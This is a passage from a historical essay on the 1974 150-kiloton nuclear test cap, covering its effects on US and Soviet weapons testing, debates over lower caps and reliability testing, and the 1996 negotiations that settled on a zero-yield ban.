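Designers did not necessarily develop every warhead that entered service after 1976 entirely under the cap. The W78 entered service only three years later, so they may well have tested it at full yield before the cap. This is less likely for the W87 and W88.

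Feiveson and colleagues thought that unlimited testing at up to 150 kilotons allowed designers to develop new types of weapons with yields of up to about 500 kilotons. The W87 and W88 fall within that range, but the B83 exceeds it. The United States had built megaton bombs since the 1950s, so the B83's designers may have relied on older full-yield tests in place of the ones they could no longer run.

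Little is public about how the laboratories certified these warheads. Miller and colleagues confirm that they used nuclear tests to develop the B83 and the new Trident II warhead. A B-1B bomber had to be able to drop the B83 at low altitude and high speed and still escape the explosion. They also discuss a plan to put a version of the W87, an existing warhead, on a small mobile missile, and they considered a nuclear test "within current yield limits" extremely important to check the new packaging and production run. Since the W87 yields about twice the cap, the test could not have been at full yield, but the laboratory evidently still expected to learn something useful from it. How far designers had to extrapolate from the tested yield to the full one remains secret.

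Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had expected a cap to hinder Washington if it wanted a major force for destroying hardened targets such as missile silos. The MX and Trident II missiles, whose warheads entered service under the cap, gave the United States much of that ability. Designers might have produced better warheads without the cap, but it did not stop the program.

The cap also did not make new missile warheads less powerful. The W87 and W88 had higher yields than the missile warheads they succeeded. Miller and colleagues point out that modernization had reduced the number of American weapons by nearly 25 percent and their total yield by 75 percent, but the cap contributed little to these reductions, which began in the 1960s as the United States retired its older and larger weapons.

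The laboratories were also working on new kinds of weapons, which the 150-kiloton cap did not prevent. The government's proposed 1988 budget for nuclear weapons research and development was $2.1 billion. According to Feiveson and colleagues, it included $480 million for devices that would channel part of a nuclear explosion's energy into a beam, such as an X-ray laser for attacking missiles and satellites. Another $428 million was for other future technology, including ways to destroy mobile missiles and heavily hardened targets. The physicist Steve Fetter saw no reasonable prospect that X-ray lasers would work against missiles.

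### Tests before and after 1976

The cap ended tests above 150 kilotons, which both countries had been carrying out regularly. Ifft counts at least 24 such Soviet tests between 1972 and the start of the limit, three of them between 1.5 and 10 megatons. He counts 13 American tests, but one of these is Cannikin, the 1971 test in the Aleutian Islands, so the total from 1972 onward is 12.

That comes to about three large American tests a year and five or six Soviet ones. Both figures are minimums, since governments often disclosed only a range of yields for a test, or nothing. But they may overstate the normal rate, because designers were hurrying to finish large tests before the deadline.

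Many tests remained lawful under the cap. By the standard public counts, the United States carried out about 230 tests between the start of 1977 and September 1992, and the Soviet Union carried out about 260, including explosions for engineering and other peaceful purposes. The last Soviet test was in October 1990. The last U.S. test, in September 1992, is the final entry in the U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2000).

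American and Soviet testing rates moved in opposite directions. The United States went from about 24 tests a year in 1972–75 to about 17 a year in 1977–85. The Soviet Union went from about 20 to about 25 a year, until Mikhail Gorbachev temporarily halted testing in 1985. The cap cannot explain the whole American decline, because the rate fell by about seven tests a year and only about three a year had been above 150 kilotons. The Soviet increase is even harder to reconcile with the idea that the cap slowed weapons work.

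The sizes of the American tests give a better idea of where the cap mattered. Von Hippel and colleagues reproduce a distribution of American yields for 1980–84 with two peaks. The first, between 5 and 15 kilotons, covers nearly 40 percent of the tests and probably consists mostly of trigger tests. The second is at higher yields, and they attribute its position to the treaty. Designers whose tests cluster near a limit would probably exceed it if they could, so the cap did constrain some of the work. But it had no direct effect on the trigger tests, which were the most common kind.

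The peak near the limit is also a small surprise. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had expected cautious Americans to stay well below it.

Some tests may have exceeded 150 kilotons. American newspapers began printing accusations of Soviet cheating, mostly leaked to conservative columnists. Scientists could not refute them, because the same seismic data could support a yield estimate above or below the limit. According to Ifft, British seismologists accounted better for the hard rock at the Soviet test site and estimated lower yields, and after years of argument American experts accepted that the British were right. He still does not know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, or how often the United States did so by accident. A few tests slightly over 150 kilotons would not change the counts much.

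### What a lower cap would have left

By the mid-1980s some members of Congress wanted a much lower cap. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop paying for American tests above 1 kiloton if the Soviet Union also stopped testing above that limit and accepted seismic stations on its territory. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure, but the House passed it again in May 1987. A Senate version would have also allowed a small number of tests up to 15 kilotons.

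Several studies from this period consider what designers could still do under different caps. Feiveson and colleagues proposed unlimited testing below 1 kiloton at one designated site in each country, plus an average of one test a year of up to 15 kilotons. Kidder (1987), in *Maintaining the US Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons during a Low-Threshold or Comprehensive Test Ban*, considered whether existing warheads would stay reliable under a low cap or a full ban. Kidder was a weapons physicist at Livermore, and members of Congress had asked for his view. Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, asked whether a full ban would defeat each of the government's stated purposes for testing.

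Von Hippel and colleagues estimated that a modern trigger cannot work as intended at yields much below 1 kiloton and needs a yield of about 10 kilotons to set off the main stage of a high-yield weapon. A cap between 1 and 10 kilotons would therefore interfere with trigger tests, while one well above 10 kilotons would allow most of them.

| Cap | New weapons | Reliability of existing weapons | Tests of effects on equipment |
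|---|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | New types up to about 500 kilotons (Feiveson and colleagues) | Full-strength trigger tests and reduced-yield tests of larger warheads | All underground tests of this kind within the cap |
| About 10 kilotons, as a quota of one test a year | Slow progress on new types up to perhaps 30 kilotons (von Hippel and colleagues) | Trigger tests at about the existing rate (von Hippel and colleagues) | The few that need a more powerful source |
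| About 1 kiloton | New types up to a few kilotons, some of them exotic (von Hippel and colleagues) | Inspection, nonnuclear tests and rebuilding, without full-strength trigger tests | All the American tests current in 1992 (Fetter) |
| Zero | No new types, but old warheads on new missiles (Fetter) | Inspection, nonnuclear tests, computer models and rebuilding (Kidder; Fetter) | X-ray machines, accelerators and other laboratory sources (Fetter) |

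The 10-kiloton row describes a quota of 10-kiloton tests combined with a 1-kiloton cap, as the Princeton researchers proposed. Without the quota, designers would make faster progress. Fetter estimated that a new warhead would need six or more tests, and von Hippel and colleagues estimated about ten even for a modest improvement to an old one. At one test a year, a single warhead would take most of a decade and use up the tests meant for reliability.

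For weapon development, lowering the cap from 150 kilotons to 10 matters much more than lowering it from 1 to zero. Harold Agnew, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote in 1977 that he did not believe tests below 5 or 10 kilotons could do much to improve the strategic arsenal, as opposed to maintaining it. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary who had also directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, told Paine in 1987 that he could support a few tests a year at 10 to 15 kilotons, with all others limited to 1 or 2.

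Tests of how equipment survives a nearby explosion need even less yield. The radiation 40 meters from a 1-kiloton explosion is about as intense as the radiation 500 meters from a 150-kiloton one. Intensity falls with the square of distance, so being 12.5 times closer makes up for a yield about 150 times smaller. Most American tests of this kind were already small, partly because small tests cost less.

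A full ban would stop some safety improvements as well as the development of new warhead types. Some older warheads contained chemical explosive that could go off in a fire or crash and scatter plutonium. Replacing it with a safer explosive meant redesigning the warhead and testing it again. Fetter thought the United States could make this change throughout its arsenal with 4 to 13 more tests over two or three years. Most electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use needed no nuclear tests. A ban also would not prevent new missiles, because they could usually carry an existing warhead. The United States had given nearly every new weapon system its own warhead, but Fetter thought this was rarely necessary.

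A lower cap is harder to monitor. Feiveson and colleagues thought that 25 to 30 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union could detect and identify even muffled explosions down to a few kilotons. They expected to measure yields to within a factor of two at 1 kiloton and within 50 percent at 15 kilotons. In a reply published alongside their article, Miller, Brown and Milo Nordyke of Livermore objected that detecting a small tremor is easier than identifying its cause. They added that the seismometers would first need calibrating against explosions of known yield, and that nobody could yet reliably measure the yield of a 1-kiloton explosion, even on site.

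The American method of measuring yield on site is harder to use for small tests. For larger tests, inspectors could place a cable in a separate hole 10 to 15 meters from the explosive. At 1 kiloton, the cable would have to be within 2 or 3 meters, so technicians from the two countries would almost have to work as one team.

### The laboratories' case for reliability tests

The laboratories disputed the claim that small tests, or none, could keep the arsenal reliable. Miller and colleagues reported that one-third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to deal with problems, and that nuclear testing had identified the problem in three-quarters of these cases. Three of the 11 new designs since 1970 had needed further tests.

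When the W80 warhead was ready for deployment, the laboratory tested it at the lowest temperature it might have to endure. Its trigger produced only a small fraction of the expected yield, too little to set off the main stage. Earlier nuclear tests had succeeded, and nonnuclear tests at the same temperature had not revealed the problem. The designers changed the warhead, and a second cold test succeeded. Years later, they still could not reproduce the original failure from basic physics.

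Another case was the W68, the Poseidon warhead, whose chemical explosive was decomposing. The laboratory rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive that it had tried during development. A test of the rebuilt version gave a lower yield than the designers expected, and they never found out why. The yield was still acceptable, but the result persuaded them to hold the Navy to a burdensome maintenance schedule.

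Miller and colleagues concluded from such cases that tests below 1 kiloton cannot reliably predict how a full trigger will perform, because small errors early in an explosion grow in later steps. They also concluded that testing keeps designers competent. Most problems in the arsenal could be solved without a nuclear test, but the people who solved them had developed their judgment through earlier tests. Miller and colleagues expected that judgment to decay without new tests, possibly in as little as three to five years, and thought preparation could slow the loss but not stop it.

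Kidder reviewed the 14 designs that opponents of a ban most often cited and concluded that the problems with those designs had little if any relevance to the 1987 arsenal. Even without nuclear tests, he had high confidence in the existing warheads and in rebuilt copies of them. But he wanted the government to fund a program to prepare for the end of testing, including securing the materials needed to rebuild old warheads.

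Fetter found that two-thirds of the problems were design errors, all of which the laboratories had found and fixed within four years of first production. By his count, a nuclear test had revealed a problem in a stockpiled weapon only once. In the other cases, tests served to assess a problem that someone already suspected.

That seems inconsistent with the laboratories' figure of three-quarters because the two sides were counting different things. In 1986 Brown wrote that nuclear testing had "discovered and/or corrected" 75 percent of the problems, a phrase that von Hippel and colleagues quote. In their 1987 report, Brown, Miller and Alonso made the stronger claim that testing had identified that share. The W80 also shows how the categories differ, because a nuclear test found its serious problem before the weapon entered the stockpile.

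If most problems are mistakes in new designs, a country that stops introducing new designs will need fewer reliability tests. The laboratories did not expect the United States to stop. They also acknowledged that sturdier warheads would depend less on testing, but these would be larger and heavier, and the military ranked small size and low weight above reliability. Part of the need for tests therefore came from what the Pentagon asked designers to build.

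Later experience suggests that weapons can be kept reliable without testing, as the critics argued, but that this takes a lot of work, as the laboratories argued. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a National Academies report, describes the academies' 2002 study as quite positive about maintaining the arsenal without nuclear explosions. The 2002 study's conditions included a skilled workforce, closer inspection of weapons, larger performance margins and strict limits on changes to the warheads. Miller, who warned in 1987 that expertise might decay within a few years, now sees no technical need to resume testing after more than thirty years without it. He credits a large program of experiments and computers about ten million times as powerful as those of the early 1990s. His confidence covers designs close to those that the United States tested before 1992, not radically new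 ones.

Even on the laboratories' account, the 150-kiloton cap did little harm to weapon reliability. They worried most about the trigger, which they could test at full strength as often as their budgets allowed. Only about one of the 16 to 20 American tests each year was for reliability, and most of these reliability tests could have continued under a cap ten times lower.

Under the cap, designers could no longer explode a large new warhead at full yield to see whether it worked. This mattered most for unfamiliar designs above about 500 kilotons, which neither military needed much by 1976. For smaller weapons, designers had to rely more on calculation and on warheads that resembled older ones, but they could still test enough to keep developing new weapons for as long as their governments wanted them.

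## Whether the cap led to a full ban or took its place

Supporters of the 150-kiloton cap called it a step toward a full ban. It committed both governments to further talks, provided for an exchange of secret information about test sites, and left only the smaller tests to ban. Critics expected it to replace a full ban. They said it made tests below 150 kilotons respectable and let the two governments claim progress while they went on testing.

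The record from 1974 to 1993 fits neither view well. The cap did little to bring about the decisions that ended testing, and it did not stop President Carter from seeking a ban in 1977. It hindered a ban most in the 1980s, when President Reagan's administration insisted on repairing the 1974 treaty before discussing further limits. But Reagan had other reasons to keep testing and would probably have refused a ban anyway.

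### The promise of further talks

The treaty's first article sets the cap and requires each side to keep its number of tests "to a minimum" and to continue negotiating toward an end to all underground weapons tests. The treaty runs for five years at a time and renews automatically unless one side gives notice or a full ban replaces it. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), a government fact sheet from when President Ford sent the treaty to the Senate, calls the promise to keep negotiating a "formal commitment."

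The 1974 treaty put this promise in its main text, which on paper went further than the 1963 treaty. The 1963 preamble also mentioned ending all tests, but the United States did not regard the preamble as legally binding, according to *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Schmalberger, 1991), a history written for a United Nations research institute. Still, the 1974 promise only required the two governments to talk, not to reach an agreement, and only they could hold each other to it.

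At the summit, Brezhnev proposed that the two sides commit to finding a solution within a set time, and suggested four or five years. Kissinger accepted the goal but refused any deadline. According to the State Department record, Nixon argued that naming a date five years away might suggest that a ban was possible by then, but "also means we would delay it until then." He preferred a promise of best efforts, and Brezhnev gave way in the same conversation.

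Nixon's argument has some merit, because governments do tend to use the time a deadline leaves them. The rush of large tests before the cap took effect is an example. Ernest Graves, the general who then oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Ernest Graves* that he saw a need for the rush. But a promise without a date also had a drawback, because if the talks failed, nothing happened and the cap renewed itself.

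The promise to keep tests to a minimum was just as loose. Schmalberger notes that some American experts took it to mean whatever number national security required, and the Soviet Union still tested more often than before.

Under the exchange of information, each government was to describe the boundaries and geology of its test sites and give the yield, depth and location of two past explosions in each distinct testing area. The other side could use those figures to work out how strongly an explosion of a given yield shook the rock there. Timerbaev, the Soviet negotiator, writes in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that agreeing to this exchange was an important event in itself, because the sites had been secret.

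But the two sides were to hand over this information when they exchanged ratification documents, which they did not do until December 1990. For most of the years the cap was in use, each government estimated the other's yields without the data that negotiators had intended for that purpose. This made it easier for American critics to accuse the Soviet Union of cheating, and those accusations became a reason not to ratify.

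### Critics who wanted a ban

Many of the countries that disliked the 1974 cap did not oppose caps in general. During the 1960s, Egypt proposed in the Geneva disarmament talks to ban tests above magnitude 4.75 and suspend all smaller ones. India suggested banning tests above the same magnitude and researching monitoring so that the limit could be lowered. Britain suggested an annual quota of tests that would shrink to zero over four or five years. According to Schmalberger, the Soviet Union replied that limits on the number or size of tests would not stop countries from building nuclear arsenals, and the United States refused to negotiate because it considered the means of verification inadequate.

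These proposals all included some way of getting to zero, while the 1974 treaty had only the promise of talks. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had foreseen the reaction in their "laughing matter" warning to Kissinger, and pointed out that Japan had already proposed in Geneva to tie a cap to a commitment to lower it. They also expected that India and Israel might sign a middle or high cap, which would make the two countries look respectable while leaving them free to develop nuclear weapons. Public critics later meant something close to this when they said the cap legitimized testing.

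A month after the treaty was signed, Inga Thorsson, Sweden's delegate to the Geneva conference (then called the CCD), was already arguing with her Soviet counterpart. She proposed an international exchange of seismic data, partly to monitor the new treaty but mainly to make a full ban verifiable.

Her predecessor, Alva Myrdal, made a broader accusation in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). According to one reviewer, she described the arms race as a cynical game that the two superpowers played against the rest of the world, and accused them of conspiring to make it permanent. More than a decade later, an article in the New York Review of Books said many people would see the failure of the test-ban talks as fully justifying her charge. Myrdal's theory explains why both governments liked a high cap. It is less convincing about the 1974 bargaining, because Brezhnev asked for a ban and Nixon refused,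 although nobody tested whether Brezhnev meant it.

William Epstein, a former United Nations official who took part in the 1963 negotiations, gave the fullest version of the complaint in a 1990 talk, *A Total Nuclear Test Ban is the Best Way to Strengthen the NPT*, published by Science for Peace. He reported that most countries thought 150 kilotons was much too high to matter militarily, and that the non-aligned states, which belonged to neither superpower's bloc, saw the treaty as "tending to legitimize continued testing." They also objected to lowering the cap in stages, because they thought this would take many years and give designers time to finish new kinds of weapons, such as X-ray lasers.

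### Critics who wanted to keep testing

American conservatives had the opposite complaint, and even perfect verification would not have answered it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) reported skeptics' fear that the cap would "freeze the great Soviet advantage in high-yield warheads." Soviet missiles were large and carried powerful warheads, many of them tested before 1976. The United States had chosen smaller missiles and warheads, and under the cap it could not test more powerful ones at full yield. Heritage complained that the designers of the MX and Trident II warheads had to fall back on older designs for this reason. It expected the Soviet Union to harden its military sites further, until only megaton weapons could destroy them.

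A cap tends to preserve whatever lead each side has gained above it. But Heritage itself traced the small American warheads to strategic choices made in the 1960s, well before the cap, and the United States still deployed new weapons that could destroy hardened targets. Heritage's other main argument, that Soviet tests since 1978 had probably exceeded the limit by a factor of two, depended on yield estimates that American experts later revised downward.

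Ifft recalls that the treaty never had much support in the United States. Supporters of testing feared that it would lead to a ban, while arms control advocates feared that it would delay one. He thinks both were only partly right. As a result, few senators had a strong reason to push for ratification, and the treaty's better verification provisions remained unused.

### Talks on a full ban, 1975–1980

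The Ford administration considered making the cap lead to a full ban. In early 1975, Lodal told Kissinger that the administration could "enhance" the treaty by adding a requirement for follow-on talks, or provisions that would produce a full ban after five to ten years. Lodal thought this would make the treaty much more attractive to Congress and the public, and that a deal with Moscow was possible. Kissinger asked for a thorough analysis.

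Lodal saw four problems with pursuing a ban. One was that if Washington reopened the question before completing the cap, Soviet leaders would have another reason to doubt that American policy was consistent. The others were the difficulty of detecting very small tests, the refusal of France and China to take part, and peaceful nuclear explosions. Lodal wrote that a ban that allowed such explosions would be a sham.

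The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions limited each one to the same 150 kilotons and did not lead to a ban on them. Lodal suspected that Igor Morokhov, the chief Soviet negotiator, wanted the treaty partly to protect his peaceful explosions program from opponents at home. Schmalberger considers the treaty a setback for a full ban because it gave these explosions a recognized place in international law. But the Soviet Union also agreed for the first time to let foreign observers attend nuclear explosions on its territory.

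Carter ordered a study of a full ban within days of taking office in January 1977. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing* shows that his officials still saw the cap as a step towards a full ban. They called the two treaties "the first real progress towards a CTB [comprehensive test ban] in many years" and agreed that the Senate should ratify them whatever else Carter decided. One option was to lower the cap to about 75 kilotons, perhaps with scheduled reductions after that. This would have answered the complaint that 150 kilotons was too high, while still allowing much of the planned work on short-range weapons. Another option was to put off talks on a ban for about two years, partly to see how the cap worked in practice, though the officials acknowledged that this would probably delay a ban.

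Carter went straight to talks on a ban, which formally opened in October 1977 with Britain taking part. The Soviet Union soon made concessions on the two issues that Ford's government had described as obstacles to moving from the cap to a ban. It offered to suspend peaceful nuclear explosions under a ban, and it agreed in principle to unmanned seismic stations on its territory.

The cap may have helped a little with inspections. In the spring of 1976, as the two countries were finishing the treaty on peaceful explosions, Gromyko first hinted to the American ambassador that some form of inspection might be possible under a full ban. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one, and Moscow was also trying to attract a new test-ban initiative from Washington.

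The talks stopped in 1980 without an agreement. The weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs had resisted a ban throughout, Carter gave priority to the strategic arms treaty, and relations with Moscow collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. These causes had little to do with the cap. If the cap had satisfied the demand for a ban, Carter would have had little reason to start the talks so soon after it took effect. The Senate did not vote on the cap while the talks continued, so the attempt at a ban may have delayed the cap's ratification.

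### Repairing the cap first

Reagan chose not to resume the talks. His administration kept to the 150-kiloton limit but said that the Senate should not ratify the 1974 treaty until the Soviet Union accepted better ways to measure its tests. The House of Representatives supported both the cap and a ban. In February 1986 it voted 268 to 148 for a resolution urging ratification of the existing treaties and new talks on a ban, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The House*.

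Reagan answered in March, in a letter published by the Reagan Library (1986). He wrote that a full ban remained a long-term goal but would have to wait for deep cuts in nuclear weapons, much better verification, a better balance of conventional forces and a time when the United States depended less on nuclear deterrence. He also listed his offers to improve verification of the cap, including an unconditional invitation in 1985 for Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada.

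The cap was useful to the administration because it gave officials something other than a ban to negotiate, and a technical problem that could occupy negotiators for years. But most of Reagan's conditions concerned the military balance, and solving the cap's verification problem would not have met them.

Other officials were more open about why they wanted to test. Von Hippel and colleagues quote Richard Wagner, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear weapons, who told Congress in 1983 that new technology helped keep Soviet leaders "feeling inferior and thus conservative." They also observe that opponents of a ban had argued mainly about verification for two decades, and turned to other reasons for testing as monitoring improved. A government with these views would have been very unlikely to accept a ban in 1985, even without the 1974 treaty.

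Officials cited the treaties to defend testing, as the critics had predicted. Reagan's letter noted that underground testing "is permitted under the existing agreements," and in 1987 an administration spokesman said American security required "some level of underground nuclear testing as permitted by existing treaties." These statements are direct evidence that the cap gave testing some legitimacy. It probably added little, though, because underground tests of any size were already legal under the 1963 treaty, and Reagan could have cited that treaty alone.

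### Gorbachev's moratorium and the step-by-step deal

In August 1985 Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. Washington refused, but he kept the moratorium going for 18 months. In July 1986 he let a private American group set up three seismic stations around the main Soviet test site. According to Schmalberger, the group's measurements of the rock there helped explain why some Soviet tests had looked too large.

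Gorbachev's moratorium put the administration under pressure at home. The LCV, an American environmental group, explained in *Nuclear Test Ban* (1986) that the House had given up on nonbinding resolutions because the president ignored them. In August 1986 the House turned instead to a binding 1-kiloton limit.

Reagan counteroffered that year that if Gorbachev would first help improve verification of the 1974 and 1976 treaties, the United States would negotiate a step-by-step program "limiting and ultimately ending nuclear testing." The House dropped its 1-kiloton measure that October, shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland. Gorbachev accepted the step-by-step approach, and in 1987 the two governments agreed to begin with the old treaties. Once both had ratified them, they would discuss lower limits, and eventually a full ban as part of a process of eliminating nuclear weapons.

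Epstein thought this schedule would delay even discussing a ban until well into the next century. He also wrote that American officials "freely admitted" that they meant the deal to relieve pressure from Congress and the public for an early ban. Epstein was a committed opponent of the policy and did not name the officials, but his account fits the policy's timing and the administration's statements about its need to test.

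The House continued to vote for a 1-kiloton limit, by smaller margins each time:

| House vote for a 1-kiloton limit | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1986 (Voteview) | 234 | 155 | 79 |
| May 1987 (Los Angeles Times) | 234 | 187 | 47 |
| Spring 1988 (Los Angeles Times) | 214 | 186 | 28 |

The shrinking margins are weak evidence that the talks were relieving the pressure. The margins could also have shrunk because the Soviet Union had resumed testing in early 1987, or because the two governments signed a treaty eliminating their medium-range missiles that December.

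The American negotiators in Geneva were not trying to end testing. Paul Robinson, who led them, had been a senior official at Los Alamos and had told Congress in 1985 that continued testing was essential to nuclear deterrence. His team and the Soviet delegation still produced strict and workable rules, helped by a joint experiment in 1988 in which each side measured an explosion at the other's test site.

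The step-by-step program ended after its first step. In January 1990, before the new rules were signed, the State Department announced that it would not move directly to talks on lower limits. According to Epstein, the Pentagon had pressed for this decision. The two presidents signed the new rules in June, and the cap finally entered into force in December.

Timerbaev credits these rules with unprecedented openness between the two countries and says that some of their elements went into the 1996 treaty. But Schmalberger explains that skill at checking a cap is only partly useful for checking a ban, because inspectors have to find secret explosions anywhere instead of measuring announced ones at known sites. The cap's seismic stations and the habit of admitting foreign inspectors were useful for both tasks, but the cables that measured yield were of little use without a declared test.

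The non-aligned states that supported a full ban had meanwhile turned to the 1963 treaty, because the 1974 treaty's promise of further talks bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1963 treaty allowed a third of its members to call a conference on amending it, and in August 1988 the non-aligned states requested one to turn the treaty into a full ban. The Soviet Union supported them, while the United States and Britain objected. The conference met in January 1991, but any of the three original parties could veto an amendment, and none was adopted.

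### How testing ended

The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990. Protests in Kazakhstan helped close its main test site in August 1991. Gorbachev declared a new moratorium that October, and Boris Yeltsin extended it for Russia. France suspended its own tests in April 1992. The Soviet collapse also made it much harder to argue that the United States needed new warheads.

That autumn, Congress added a section on nuclear testing to an energy and water spending bill. The law stopped American tests for nine months, until July 1993. It then allowed no more than 15 tests through September 1996, mainly to make existing weapons safer, with a few for reliability and for Britain, which used the Nevada site. From October 1996 it forbade American tests unless another country tested after that date. It also required the president to produce a plan for achieving a multilateral ban by then.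 President George H. W. Bush objected to the restrictions but signed the bill, which also funded a particle accelerator in Texas.

The 1974 treaty had very little to do with this. Congress limited the number and purpose of tests, not their yield, and it acted after Moscow had stopped testing, without waiting for the lower caps promised by the step-by-step program. According to Ifft, Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests under the new rules before American testing stopped. American inspectors never monitored a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union had already stopped testing. The campaign for a 1-kiloton limit may have helped more, since it had already persuaded the House several times that Congress could restrict testing through its control of the budget.

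The law also set the kind of deadline that Nixon had refused in 1974. He had warned that setting a deadline would delay a ban until that date, and France and China did hurry to finish their own tests before the 1996 treaty. But in July 1993 President Clinton extended the American moratorium instead of using any of the 15 tests the law permitted, and negotiations on a full ban began in Geneva the following January. The treaty opened for signature on September 24, 1996, six days before the law's deadline. The end of the Cold War made the treaty possible, but the deadline gave negotiators a reason to finish, which the open-ended promise of 1974 had not.

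## Why the 1996 treaty chose zero over a low cap

When talks on a full test ban opened in Geneva in January 1994, all five recognized nuclear powers wanted to keep setting off some explosions, most of them very small. They tried for a year and a half to agree on a size limit, but the treaty they signed in 1996 bans all nuclear explosions.

The fullest account is Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Johnson coordinated Greenpeace's test-ban campaign and later reported on the talks from Geneva for a group of British organizations. She knows the negotiations closely and sympathizes with the campaigners who tried to influence them.

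### The explosions each nuclear power wanted to keep

The five powers discussed exemptions in private, under the heading "activities not prohibited." They were mainly interested in hydronuclear experiments, in which a weapon's core starts a nuclear chain reaction but releases very little energy. They never debated the proposed yield limits in the full conference, but other delegations learned of them.

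President Clinton's administration considered a 1-kiloton cap in 1993 but chose a full ban instead. It counted any yield up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT equivalent as zero. The figure came from an American safety standard, which requires that a weapon hit by a bullet or dropped have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above that amount. Officials called the allowance a margin for error, not a threshold.

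| Who wanted it | Largest explosion exempted | What it would have allowed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1994 | 1.8 kilograms | The smallest hydronuclear experiments |
| Britain | about 45 kilograms | Larger hydronuclear experiments |
| Russia | 10 tons | Larger hydronuclear experiments |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | Partial tests of new warhead triggers |
| China, if there had to be a number | perhaps 500 tons | Tests of new miniature warheads |
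| Pentagon, June 1995 | 500 tons | Tests of new miniature warheads |

The largest of these figures, 500 tons, is nearly 280,000 times the smallest but only 1/300 of the 1974 cap. The last column draws partly on Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. They calculated that designers could study fusion and partly check a new trigger at 100 to 200 tons. American campaigners argued that designers could test complete new warheads of very low yield at 500 tons.

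Some of the powers also wanted exemptions unrelated to small yields. Britain proposed allowing tests in "exceptional circumstances" to check that weapons were safe, and France suggested one test every five or ten years. China wanted to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for engineering. It otherwise favored banning any explosion that released nuclear energy, because it thought the more advanced powers would gain most from loopholes.

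### How the exemptions unravelled

Each yield limit suited the country that proposed it. The five nuclear powers differed in their test records and their skill at computer simulation, so the smallest exemption useful to France was far larger than the one the United States said it needed. Johnson concludes that the nuclear powers competed over exemptions and so failed to get a treaty that would have served their shared interests.

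The nuclear powers also lost time. The non-aligned states wanted a treaty before April 1995, when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would meet to decide whether to extend it. In mid-1994 many delegations were willing to tolerate hydronuclear experiments to meet that date. But France, China and Britain blocked the committee chairman's attempt to introduce a complete draft. France wanted no major decisions before its presidential election in May 1995, and China was still testing. Johnson thinks the nuclear powers missed their best chance of a treaty with a low threshold because of the delay.

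The proposal to allow safety tests was the first to be abandoned. The United States, Russia and China opposed it because nobody could verify that a country was not using such tests to improve its weapons. India and Pakistan said that countries should get rid of any weapon whose safety was in doubt. Britain and France dropped the proposal on April 6, 1995, just before the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference began.

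Verification was at first an argument for exempting hydronuclear experiments, since nobody could reliably detect them. From early 1995, opponents of the exemption used verification to argue against it. Preparations for a permitted experiment at a test site could look just like preparations for a forbidden one, so an exemption would give a cheating country an excuse and other countries a reason for suspicion.

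The conference extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely on May 11, which took away much of the non-nuclear states' leverage. China tested a weapon four days later. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight tests in the South Pacific. The same month, the American defense secretary, William Perry, acknowledged that Washington was considering limits of up to "several hundred tons." The Pentagon had first asked for a kiloton, then lowered its request to 500 tons.

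Many non-nuclear states felt cheated. The Dutch ambassador called a meeting on June 27 to bring the question back into the open, and opposition to any threshold hardened there. Johnson summed up the mood at the time by saying that the nuclear powers could have a treaty or more tests, but would "not now get both."

U.S. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had asked JASON, a panel of senior scientists who advise the government, to study the question. In a report released on August 4, the panel found that explosions below a kiloton would do little to keep the arsenal safe. Even the weapons laboratories were divided, because a well-funded program to maintain warheads without testing now gave some of their scientists a reason to accept a ban.

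Chirac's announcement had set off protests around the world and boycotts of French wine. On August 10 the French ambassador told the conference that France would accept an Australian draft forbidding "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion." A Foreign Ministry spokesman had confirmed the day before that this meant zero yield. On August 11 Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban."

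Britain followed the United States in accepting a zero limit in September 1995. China dropped its own proposed wording in March 1996 but still wanted the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions. Russia was angry that the United States had moved without it and did not formally accept zero until May 1996.

French diplomats claim credit for the breakthrough, while Johnson gives much of it to campaigners, who put the White House under heavy pressure that summer. But Clinton also needed the JASON report, which weakened the military case for small tests, and the maintenance program, which gave the laboratories something in return.

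Clinton attached six safeguards to his decision, much as Kennedy had accepted four in 1963. They included generous funding for the laboratories and readiness to resume testing. He also said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if his advisers could no longer vouch for a critical type of weapon. Britain and Russia made similar statements. The nuclear powers gave up their exemptions for small explosions but made clear they might leave the treaty if they needed larger ones.

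### "Some gas" and "no gas"

The economist Thomas Schelling explained thirty years earlier why zero might be easier to agree on than a small number. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he asks why armies did not use poison gas against each other in the Second World War. They could have followed many other rules, such as using gas only against soldiers or only in defense. But enemies who can't negotiate have to guess which rule the other side will follow, and "no gas" was the one rule both could guess.

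He applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons in war. If each side may use a few, no particular number is an obvious place to stop: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" Once an army has used a bomb on one important target, a second will seem nearly as important.

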